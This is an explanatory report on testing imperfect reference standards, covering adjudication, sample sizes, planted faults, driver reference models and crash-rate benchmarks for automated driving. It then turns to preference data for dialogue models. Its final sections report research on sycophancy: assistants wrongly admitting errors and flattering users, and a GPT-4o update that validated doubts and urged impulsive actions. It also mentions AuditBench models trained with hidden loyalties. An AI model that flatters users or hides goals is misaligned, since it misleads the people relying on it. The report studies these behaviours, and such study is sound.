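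The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by adjudicating only the cases where two tests disagree. Even settling those cases by coin toss would raise the tests' apparent agreement. This can be fixed by also adjudicating a random sample of the cases where the tests agree, then weighting each group by its share of all cases.

Checking a sample from each combination of test results can save a lot of work. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) give an invented example in which 3,000 specimens are given both an old and a new test. A perfect third test is then applied to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. Judged against the old test alone, the new test seems to detect 90% of positive specimens, but the weighted estimate using the third test is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. They calculate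 that these 800 third tests give as precise an estimate as about 1,450 on specimens chosen without regard to the first two results.

Gorbett and colleagues check agreements without an adjudicator by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, so a low count doesn't show that the reference is reliable.

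### How many cases are enough

If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of cases, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on the fault rate of about $3/n$. So if 300 cases contain no faults, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without faults. If one fault appears, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

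Under the rule, an overseer who checks 300 of the 9,410 agreements in the first row of the table and finds no errors can exclude an error rate above 1%. That still allows up to 94 hidden errors, about as many as the disagreements revealed. In the third row, where 48 errors are hidden, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time.

The simple rule has three conditions:

- *The cases are independent.* Three hundred video frames from one drive are closer to one case than to 300. Venkat and Anjali dealt with a similar problem by also calculating their uncertainty over whole databases, of which they had 11 and 20, because questions about the same database tend to go wrong together.
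- *The claim covers the same mix of cases as the sample.* As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 cases were at night, the limit for night driving is 10%.
- *The reviewers would have noticed a fault.* *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If reviewers notice only a fraction $c$ of faults, the limit becomes $3/(nc)$. With $c$ at one third, 300 clean cases support 3%, not 1%.

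Even 30,000 cases may be far too few to test for severe faults. If 1 in 10,000 lane changes caused an accident, a fleet that makes a million lane changes a day could cause 100 accidents a day. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

They got around this by searching for failures. They gave language models school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered. In one template, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They first sampled problems evenly and checked which ones the model got wrong, then sampled more from the values that appeared in those problems, and repeated the process. They then weighted each result by how common that problem is under even sampling. This took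 up to 156 times fewer runs than even sampling to reach the same precision.

Test results must be weighted by how often each condition occurs in real use. Suppose a tester runs half of all trials on wet roads at night, conditions found in 1 in 1,000 real trips, and the reference fails in 10% of those trials and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, not the 1 in 20 seen in the unweighted trials. The search also can't focus until it has found a first failure, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. A driving test also has no answer key, unlike a maths problem.

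A reference policy gives probabilities, so a tester can estimate the risk of a mistake without waiting for one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer and extrapolated from the ten worst prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts assume that real use resembles the test, so they can cover more cases of the same kind but not kinds of cases that the test left out.

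### How far to trust the reviewers

Developers often report how often two reviewers agree. When faults are rare, this figure is almost meaningless. If each of two reviewers flags 1% of cases and they never flag the same one, they agree on 98% of cases. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In this example kappa is about −0.01, which correctly indicates that the reviewers agree no more than chance would predict. But kappa does not measure correctness. Two reviewers who learned the same wrong rule can have a kappa of 1. The FDA also points out that agreement figures, including kappa, change with how common the condition is, even if neither test changes. It is better to report agreement on faulty and faultless cases separately.

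AI reviewers are cheap enough to use in large panels, but models share so many errors that a panel adds less than the same number of independent reviewers would. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading models together provide about two independent votes. Adding a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared one such judge with language models and found that both made mistakes in the same places.

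Planted faults test reviewers against a known answer. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which editors added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent the papers to several hundred human reviewers. The reviewers found about three of the nine errors on average.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that AI systems caught the first batch of planted errors so easily that the test was useless. The researchers made harder ones by deleting key passages as well as altering text. Planted errors also need checking. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a manual audit of 40 found that 33 were genuine, two were not errors, and five were ambiguous.

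*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. Auditors found these behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on demonstrations of them. A tester who plants tailgating in a reference policy should therefore retrain it on recordings of tailgaters, since that is how the real fault would arise.

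The largest limitation of testing with planted faults is that they tend to be easier to find than real ones. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of fault in correct answers, 60 of each kind. Their software withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of fault, but only 43.7% of the answers that were already wrong. The 70% to 100% range also overstates how well the software detects planted faults, because it had withheld a third or more of the same answers before they were altered. Such a test therefore needs to include the unaltered answers as a control.

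Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted faults and find 14 real ones. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there are 20 in total, but if they catch only 44% of real faults, there are about 32. In software testing, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just) reports that tests that detect more planted faults also tend to detect more of a set of 357 real ones. That supports using planted faults to compare detectors more than it supports assuming that detectors catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones. Planting faults also requires knowing which faults to plant, as *Auditing the Audit* (2026) observes.

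### Replacing the reference

A developer can test a reference by building a second one from other people, or under other conditions, and running the detector again. In the merging example, if the second reference also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first, and the overseer keeps only the alarms that both raise, 590 alarms fall to about 115. The system is at fault in 78% of those, up from 16%. If the second reference instead repeats half of the first one's errors, about 340 alarms remain, and the system is at fault in only 27%. The test therefore works well only if the references have different faults, and it can't reveal a fault that both share with the system.

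*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a human reference can change with the test conditions. The study tested 120 people on 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers, and gave the same questions to 20 AI models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only six models beat them.

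Few developers report enough detail to tell which kind of human baseline they used. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of this type. About half had no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. On one test that involved small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, but participants in the new study scored at most 60.6%, perhaps because they couldn't zoom in.

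They recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring, showing people the question first, and letting them see the necessary detail. They also recommend reporting viewing conditions, the number of participants per question and how well the participants agreed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, adds participants' qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

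Replacing the reference matters even more when a developer is choosing between two systems. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. Similarly, a reference policy that tailgates would make a car that tailgates in the same way look better than one that does not.

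### Situations the reference never met

A reference policy outputs probabilities for any situation, including ones unlike anything in its data. The simplest way to look for such situations is to count recordings by condition, such as road type, weather and time of day, and list the combinations that have none. A developer can also measure how far a new situation is from the nearest recorded ones, or train several imitators on the same data and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. However, the imitators may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, so agreement between them doesn't show that the data covers a situation.

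To test such a check, the developer can remove every recording of snow, retrain the reference and see whether the check responds to snow. Success would show that the check can detect that one omission, but it could still miss a hazard that the sensors don't record, such as the child's feet behind the van.

When the check flags a case, the detector should abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case to a person or a cautious fallback. The developer should report abstentions separately from clean results. If they counted as clean, a system could lower its anomaly score by spending more time in situations the reference doesn't cover.

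A rule for when to abstain can withhold correct answers and let wrong ones through. On their second set of questions, Venkat and Anjali found that the original rule withheld 49.0% of correct answers and 54.8% of wrong ones, which is barely better than withholding at random. A rule based mainly on whether five attempts gave the same result withheld only 8.8% of correct answers, but also only 35.6% of wrong ones. A developer should set limits for both rates in advance and make sure enough people are available to handle the cases the detector passes on.

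### Upkeep and retirement

A reference that passes these tests can still go out of date, and repeating the tests later requires keeping more than the policy. Venkat and Anjali had stored a hash of their scoring rules, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but they lost the test software and some of the prompts within two weeks. When they rebuilt them and relabelled the original answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6% because the rebuilt labeller was more lenient. A version record should therefore include the test cases, the adjudicators' instructions and verdicts, the version of any AI judge, the thresholds and the test software.

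It makes sense to repeat the tests when

- the developer changes the system, the reference, the sensors or the threshold;
- conditions change, for instance with a new traffic law or a new city;
- the detector abstains or raises alarms much more often, or much less often, than before;
- adjudicators start ruling against the reference more often;
- someone finds a fault in a person, model or dataset that contributed to the reference.

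The fourth trigger also indicates when to retire the reference. With yes-or-no decisions, the reference is wrong in more than half of the disagreements exactly when it makes more errors than the system overall. This holds however correlated their errors are, because shared errors add equally to both totals. The test requires representative cases, sound adjudication and a reasonable number of disagreements. If the reference is wrong in 60 out of 100 disagreements, that is only borderline evidence that it makes more errors than the system.

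The FDA notes that a new test will agree poorly with the old one whether it is better or worse, so the rate of disagreement alone can't show which test is better.

Once a system outperforms its reference, the reference should no longer set the pass mark, and the system should no longer be trained to match it. The reference can still help detect the system's errors for a while. In the original example, the reference makes five times as many errors as the system, yet comparing the two reveals 95 of the system's 100 errors. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1%, the two still disagree on 509 of 10,000 decisions, but the system is wrong in fewer than ten of those. Adjudicators then have to review more than 50 disagreements to find each system error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the errors are, and a system with fewer errors overall may still make more of the dangerous ones.

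Repairing the reference is sometimes better than discarding it. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) corrected the reference answers in 15 popular tests of language models and found that the wrong answers had hidden leading models' failures on some simple problems. The adjudicated disagreements can be used to correct a reference policy in the same way. If the developer makes the system itself the next reference, all its remaining errors become faults shared by the system and its reference. The new reference then has to go through the whole procedure, and the old one is worth keeping for comparison.

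## Reference drivers and crash records in automated driving

Adjudicators can check a reference policy more easily when they know what it should represent. Vehicle regulators have chosen a human driver as their reference, and they have been working out for years what that driver would do.

In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum approved two regulations on automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under the conditions they are designed for. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the global regulation as No. 26 and reports that at least two rounds of amendments to both texts should follow, with final drafts due by January 2029.

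Neither text took effect immediately. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to No. 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each participating country is expected to start writing the global regulation into national law or explain in writing why it can't.

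### The competent and careful driver

The draft global regulation, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, requires a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The word "careful" makes this stricter than a comparison with average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Two other clauses require that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". Neither mentions a human, so a system could match a good driver and still break the rules.

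Manufacturers show compliance mainly through a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must report incidents after the cars are on sale. Japan's representative told the forum, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts, that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). An approval authority reviews the safety case under No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

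This leaves open who the competent and careful driver is. A proposed explanation in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the driver as a "general concept" and says manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may model a reference driver, describe the behaviour they expect, or do both, and the proposal favours none of these approaches. It also says that data about drivers need to be properly selected and interpreted.

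Groups with opposite interests have objected to this openness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the standard sets no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence, and would prefer specific scenarios with measurable criteria. Consumer Reports (2026), which represents car buyers, accepts the comparison with a human driver in principle but calls it "by itself insufficient" without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases so that manufacturers don't just approve themselves. The two groups disagree about who should do the checking, but both are probably right that a manufacturer could meet the standard by choosing an undemanding reference driver. The older rules for motorway driving do specify a reference driver, but they show that specifying one isn't enough either.

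### Two drivers made of formulas

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. The regulation requires the system to avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver could prevent. To judge which crashes such a driver could prevent, an assessor can take guidance from either of two computer models of a driver. Both models can brake but not steer.

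The simpler one, called the threshold model here, works as follows when another car cuts in from the next lane:

1. Ignore the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane. Cars normally wander that much.
2. Once it leaves this zone, take 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Take another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Brake only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. This is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing.
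5. Reach full braking, about 7.6 metres per second squared, after 0.6 seconds.

The delay in steps 2 and 3 is 1.15 seconds, no matter how suddenly the other car moves. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model is ready to brake, compared with 1.25 metres if it drifts at 1.5 metres per second.

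The other model, the *fuzzy safety model*, is designed to anticipate conflicts. It uses the other car's movement to predict whether the two paths will cross and whether the gap would then be too short. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when a defensive driver would start making room, and the critical score rises when a crash is imminent. While the critical score is zero, the model brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared in proportion to the proactive score, so a score of 0.5 produces braking of 2. If the critical score is above zero, braking can reach 6.

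### Replaying near-crashes

Until recently, the only published test of these models used everyday traffic, in which drivers seldom have to do anything difficult. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) instead used 38 near-crashes in which a car cut in and the driver braked in time. These cases were selected from an American study that recorded the normal driving of more than 3,000 volunteers.

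For each case, they reconstructed both cars' movements from video and removed the volunteer's reaction, so that the car continued at a constant speed. Then they let each model do the braking. As a control, they also ran the cases with no braking, and 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the person | 27 (79%) | 10 (26%) |
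| Median difference from the person | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model crashed in three cases where ordinary volunteers had avoided a crash, or one in eight of the cases that needed a reaction. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. The other car was typically still 23 centimetres short of the lane line when the volunteers started braking, and 24 centimetres over it when the threshold model did.

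A reference driver that reacts late lowers the pass mark. Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second slower. The threshold model loses 11.5 metres of the gap during its delay and about 9.5 metres more while braking to match the other car's speed, so it avoids a crash only if the gap is at least 21 metres when the other car leaves the wandering zone. Someone who brakes as hard but half a second sooner needs 16 metres. An automated system that crashes when the gap is 18 metres would do no worse than the model, even though that person would have avoided the crash.

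The choice of cases favours the humans, since drivers in near-crashes avoided crashing by definition, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Drivers crashed in only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their cases, while the model failed in three of 38. However, 38 cases are too few to estimate the model's failure rate accurately, and they cover only one type of conflict.

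The volunteers were also not especially careful drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, and drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently would mostly not have triggered the recording. Olleja and colleagues excluded cases where distraction had contributed, but they think the sample is closer to average drivers, or somewhat worse. A model of a careful driver should therefore brake earlier than these people did, which makes the threshold model look even worse and the fuzzy model look better.

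The fuzzy model still seems to brake too readily. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. In the earlier test on everyday traffic, it often braked for cars that never crossed the line. If a model like this is the benchmark, a crash that no person could have prevented can be classed as "preventable", because the model has already slowed down for a harmless wobble before the real danger begins. The pass mark would then be higher than lawmakers intended. A regulator who wants safer cars might accept this, but it should be a deliberate decision.

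Other driver models have failed more basic tests. Automated cars often use a model to predict how people nearby will respond to them, and Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink published a way of validating such models in 2022. They rebuilt one from an existing car controller, with a reward function inferred from human driving, and compared its behaviour with recordings of real traffic. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and it chose the right general manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions. Some of the failures may be due to the rebuilding, but a model can look sensible in its designers' simple simulations and still drive very badly.

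### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. No one drives like this all the time, so the standard is higher than average human driving, but it is still a human standard because the reaction times come from people.

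Engström and colleagues at Waymo based those reaction times on surprise. A driver expects the car in the next lane to stay there. As it drifts across, evidence builds up against that expectation, and the driver reacts once there is enough. Evidence builds up faster in a sudden swerve than in a slow drift, so the reaction time depends on the situation. The threshold model lacks this feature, and Olleja and colleagues suggest considering the surprise-based approach for future benchmarks.

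In 2022 Waymo researchers compared their software with NIEON in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, putting each in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84% with NIEON and by 93% with the software.

These cases have the opposite bias from the near-crashes, since each one is in the sample only because a person failed to avoid it. An attentive driver will look good in a set of crashes where some of the drivers were inattentive. Testing a reference on both kinds of case would help bracket its true performance. Waymo also built the reference, the software and the simulation, so an independent replication would be more useful than another test by the company.

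A narrower limitation of NIEON is also that it starts with a conflict already developing. It can show how an attentive driver would respond, but not how often a careful driver would have been in that position. Someone who slows down near a school may never have to brake hard there. Detecting the effect of that caution requires a record of how often things go wrong per mile.

### Comparing crash rates

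A crash-rate benchmark compares the number of crashes per distance driven for people and for automated cars, without using a model of the driver. There are many ways to choose the human crash rate, and the choice can reverse the result.

The table uses an invented robotaxi fleet with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles. Each row adds one more adjustment to the human rate. Only the 32% in the second row is a real estimate.

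| Human benchmark | Human rate | The fleet looks |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in police records | 2.00 | 25% worse |
| Plus the 32% of injury crashes that police never record | 2.94 | 15% better |
| On the fleet's own streets, where people crash 30% more often | 3.82 | 35% better |
| Without impaired drivers, who have 20% of the crashes in 2% of the miles | 3.12 | 20% better |
| In newer cars, which crash 20% less often | 2.50 | the same |

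*Under-reporting* matters because robotaxi crashes are recorded more completely than those of human drivers. Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA, and their cars have cameras and sensors that register minor contacts. Human drivers often settle minor crashes between themselves without reporting them. NHTSA has estimated that police reports miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injury. Correcting for the missing injury crashes multiplies the human rate by almost 1.5, and the accuracy of that correction depends on surveys of people who didn't report their crashes. Comparisons of severe crashes are more reliable because those crashes rarely go unrecorded, but there are fewer of them to compare.

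The human and fleet crash rates also have to use the same unit. If people have 1,000 two-car crashes in a billion miles, there is one crash per million miles but two crashed cars. A fleet counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human rate should count cars too. Counting crashes instead would halve the human rate and make the fleet look twice as bad by comparison.

Comparing a city robotaxi with human drivers on similar roads usually raises the human crash rate, because busy junctions produce more minor crashes per mile than motorways. If a fleet avoids snow or difficult streets, the human benchmark should exclude them too. Even within one city, the fleet may spend most of its time in a few dense neighbourhoods. Comparing it with humans in similar vehicles usually lowers the human rate. Robotaxis are new and well maintained, while the average car on the road is more than ten years old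 and may lack automatic braking. Measuring what the automated driver adds therefore requires a comparison with people driving equally modern cars.

### Should drunk drivers count?

About 30% of US road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver. Whether the human baseline for automated driving should include drunk drivers depends on what the comparison is for.

A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should include drunk drivers in its benchmark, as long as robotaxis replace the whole mix of driving. Robotaxis may even replace more drunk driving than average, since people take taxis home from bars. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, the driver they replace was probably sober. The UN standard uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark, which clearly excludes drunk drivers. It also excludes people who were texting or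 falling asleep, but they are much harder to remove from the crash data. Blood tests often identify drunk drivers after a serious crash, while few people admit to texting, and nobody knows exactly how many miles people drive drunk or while texting.

This choice matters most for a system that is only slightly better than average. Under the table's assumptions, removing impaired drivers turns a 10% advantage over the average into a 10% disadvantage, but reduces an 85% advantage only to 82%.

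### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo has reported advantages of that size. Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks for the same cities. Crashes with serious or worse injuries were 85% less frequent for Waymo's cars. Even if careful people had only half as many such crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 70% lower than theirs.

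A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re uses liability claims, which avoid some of the problems with police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, the figures were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference. Claims are also biased, because they depend partly on who was to blame and on whether anyone filed one. But this bias is different enough from the bias in police records that the agreement between the studies is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than average drivers where they operate.

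Critics reply that this doesn't settle whether the cars are safe enough. Americans had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, and a record of this length can't show much about fatal crashes. The company's software also changes continually, so a long record combines many versions, and its average may not apply to a new version or a new city with snow.

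Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the more fundamental objection that a lower average is not sufficient if the system transfers risk to vulnerable people or drives negligently in particular situations. Suppose that people in cars make up 90% of the injuries caused by human drivers, and pedestrians the other 10%. A fleet that halved injuries to people in cars but doubled injuries to pedestrians would still reduce the total by 35%. This possibility is a reason to require every company to publish separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as Waymo has done. Waymo's figures for these groups were also much lower than the human benchmarks.

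An automated driver can also have a good crash record despite a fault, because crash rates leave out illegal driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing.

Outsiders need better data to check any of these claims. Consumer Reports asks regulators to collect both the number of crashes and the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash rates can't be calculated without mileage. It also wants reports to include whether the car was outside its intended conditions and whether a remote operator was involved. Otherwise, a company could make its record look better by having people handle the hardest moments.

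### Copying the rolling stop

Crash records don't capture driving habits that look harmless, and a reference built from human driving can include those habits as correct behavior. Many American drivers slow down at stop signs without fully stopping, and Tesla built this habit into its "Full Self-Driving" test software. With certain settings, a car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good and the speed limits were low.

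NHTSA objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the rolling-stop feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Engineers had deliberately written the rolling stop as an option, but a network trained on recordings of the same drivers would learn to do it without anyone making that decision.

If such a network were the reference, a detector would flag cars that stop fully, just as it flags careful drivers when most people tailgate. As with tailgating, crash records would help little in filtering out the habit of not stopping fully.

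The traffic code is an obvious source of corrections to the human baseline, and the draft UN rule about obeying it would override the human habit. But the code doesn't settle every case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that traffic laws differ between places and often require judgement. For example, a reference driver that never breaks a rule could be stuck indefinitely behind a fallen tree if getting past it meant crossing a solid line.

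### Benchmarks that forgive what the human did

Researchers who test planning software face the same problem when they score it by written rules. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, starts from recorded traffic and scores the path that a planner proposes. The score depends on several checks, including whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. Its second version, from 2025, adds a filter. For each check $m$, which equals 0 for a complete failure and 1 for a pass, the planner receives

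$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0,\\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the recorded human failed a check in that scene, the planner passes it automatically.

The filter keeps a planner from losing points for doing the sensible thing. The human may have crossed into the opposite lane to get past a double-parked van, or the map may be wrong about where the road ends. But the formula excuses any breach of the same type as the human's, whatever the cause. If the human ran a red light out of impatience, a planner that also runs it scores as well on that check as one that stops. If the human put a wheel over the edge of the road to give a cyclist room, a planner can leave the road on the other side, for no reason, and still pass.

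The filter hides a human fault only in scenes where the fault occurred, so its effect depends on how common those scenes are. To show the size of the effect, developers could publish scores with and without the filter, along with how often it applies to each rule. Someone could then review a sample of the excused breaches and judge whether the human had a good reason. The planner's breach should stay excused only if the same reason applied to it.

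Scoring a planner by its distance from the recorded path is a poor alternative, because a planner can closely match a human's path over the next few seconds and still drive badly. In 2023 Dauner and colleagues compared planners on another benchmark, nuPlan, by how closely they predicted the human's path and how well they drove when they controlled the car in simulation. A planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula used in the merging experiments, drove very well but predicted the human path poorly. A simple network that was among the best at predicting the path drove badly.

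### Validating a reference driver for its use

A reference driver can be adequate for one purpose and unsuitable for another. The fuzzy model avoided every crash in the replayed cases, so its early braking might be tolerable in a cautious backup system, but it also makes the model a poor standard for deciding which crashes people could have prevented. A crash-rate benchmark can support a claim about a whole fleet, but investigators can't use it to determine whether a particular crash was avoidable.

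How a model is validated therefore has to depend on how it will be used. For models that decide which crashes are preventable, Olleja and colleagues recommend checking when the model brakes as well as how many crashes it has, since a model can avoid every crash by braking at everything. The remaining rows of the table apply the same principle to the other uses.

| Use of the reference driver | Validation it needs |
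|---|---|
| Deciding whether a crash was preventable | Replay near-crashes and crashes for each type of conflict, and compare outcomes and reaction times with those of attentive people |
| Predicting what other drivers will do | Let the model drive from recorded starting points, then check its choice of manoeuvre, its path and speed, and any crashes |
| Setting a crash rate to beat | Match reporting, units, roads and vehicles, state which drivers are included, and show the result under other reasonable choices |
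| Detecting unusual driving, or training a system to imitate people | Check common habits against traffic law and expert judgement, including habits that have never caused a recorded crash |
| Excusing rule breaches in a benchmark | Review a sample of the excused breaches, and publish scores with and without the excuse |

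## Labellers, experts and crowds as references for dialogue

In driving, an adjudicator can often settle a dispute by checking whether a car crashed, but most conversations leave no such evidence, and many have no single right reply. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, and people who want caution in safety-critical advice may dislike it in casual chat. Two good replies can also share almost no words, so comparing a system's reply with any one written reply mostly measures differences in wording.

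Developers build references for dialogue from four kinds of evidence:

- *Written demonstrations.* People, or existing models, write ideal replies, and the developer fine-tunes a model on them.
- *Preference votes.* People see two or more replies and pick the best. A reward model then learns to predict their choices.
- *Expert answers.* Doctors or other specialists write replies, or criteria for grading replies.
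- *Crowd verdicts.* Many people comment on the same situation and vote on each other's comments.

Because replies differ in wording, researchers usually reduce each one to a simple judgement, such as whether it takes the user's side, and then compare how often models and people do this.

A well-known flaw of preference votes is that people like to hear that they are right. A model that learns from these votes can become *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear.

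### What the votes reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

To see whether human votes encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the model

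$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much voters like the feature, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of a vote. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, though, and voters rewarded truthfulness too.

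Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply supported it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which voters preferred the more supportive reply minus the share in which they preferred the less supportive one.

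| Dataset | Voters | More supportive | Equal | Less supportive | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

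Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account that models learn to flatter from voters. Voters' preference for support is small overall and often largest where support is appropriate. However, the last column shows that Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured replies that backed people who were in the wrong. The three datasets differ in their conversations as well as their voters, so the voters may not fully explain this result.

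A small preference can also have a large effect after training. When the replies in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in support, voters chose the more supportive one about 59% of the time. If a reward model learns this as a fixed bonus for support, the usual formula for turning votes into rewards gives a bonus of $\log(0.59/0.41)$, or about 0.36. Under a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the best policy then multiplies the odds of a supportive reply over an equally good unsupportive one by $e^{0.36/0.05}$, which is more than 1,000. This is an extreme case, because real reward models also learn when support is unwelcome.

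### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

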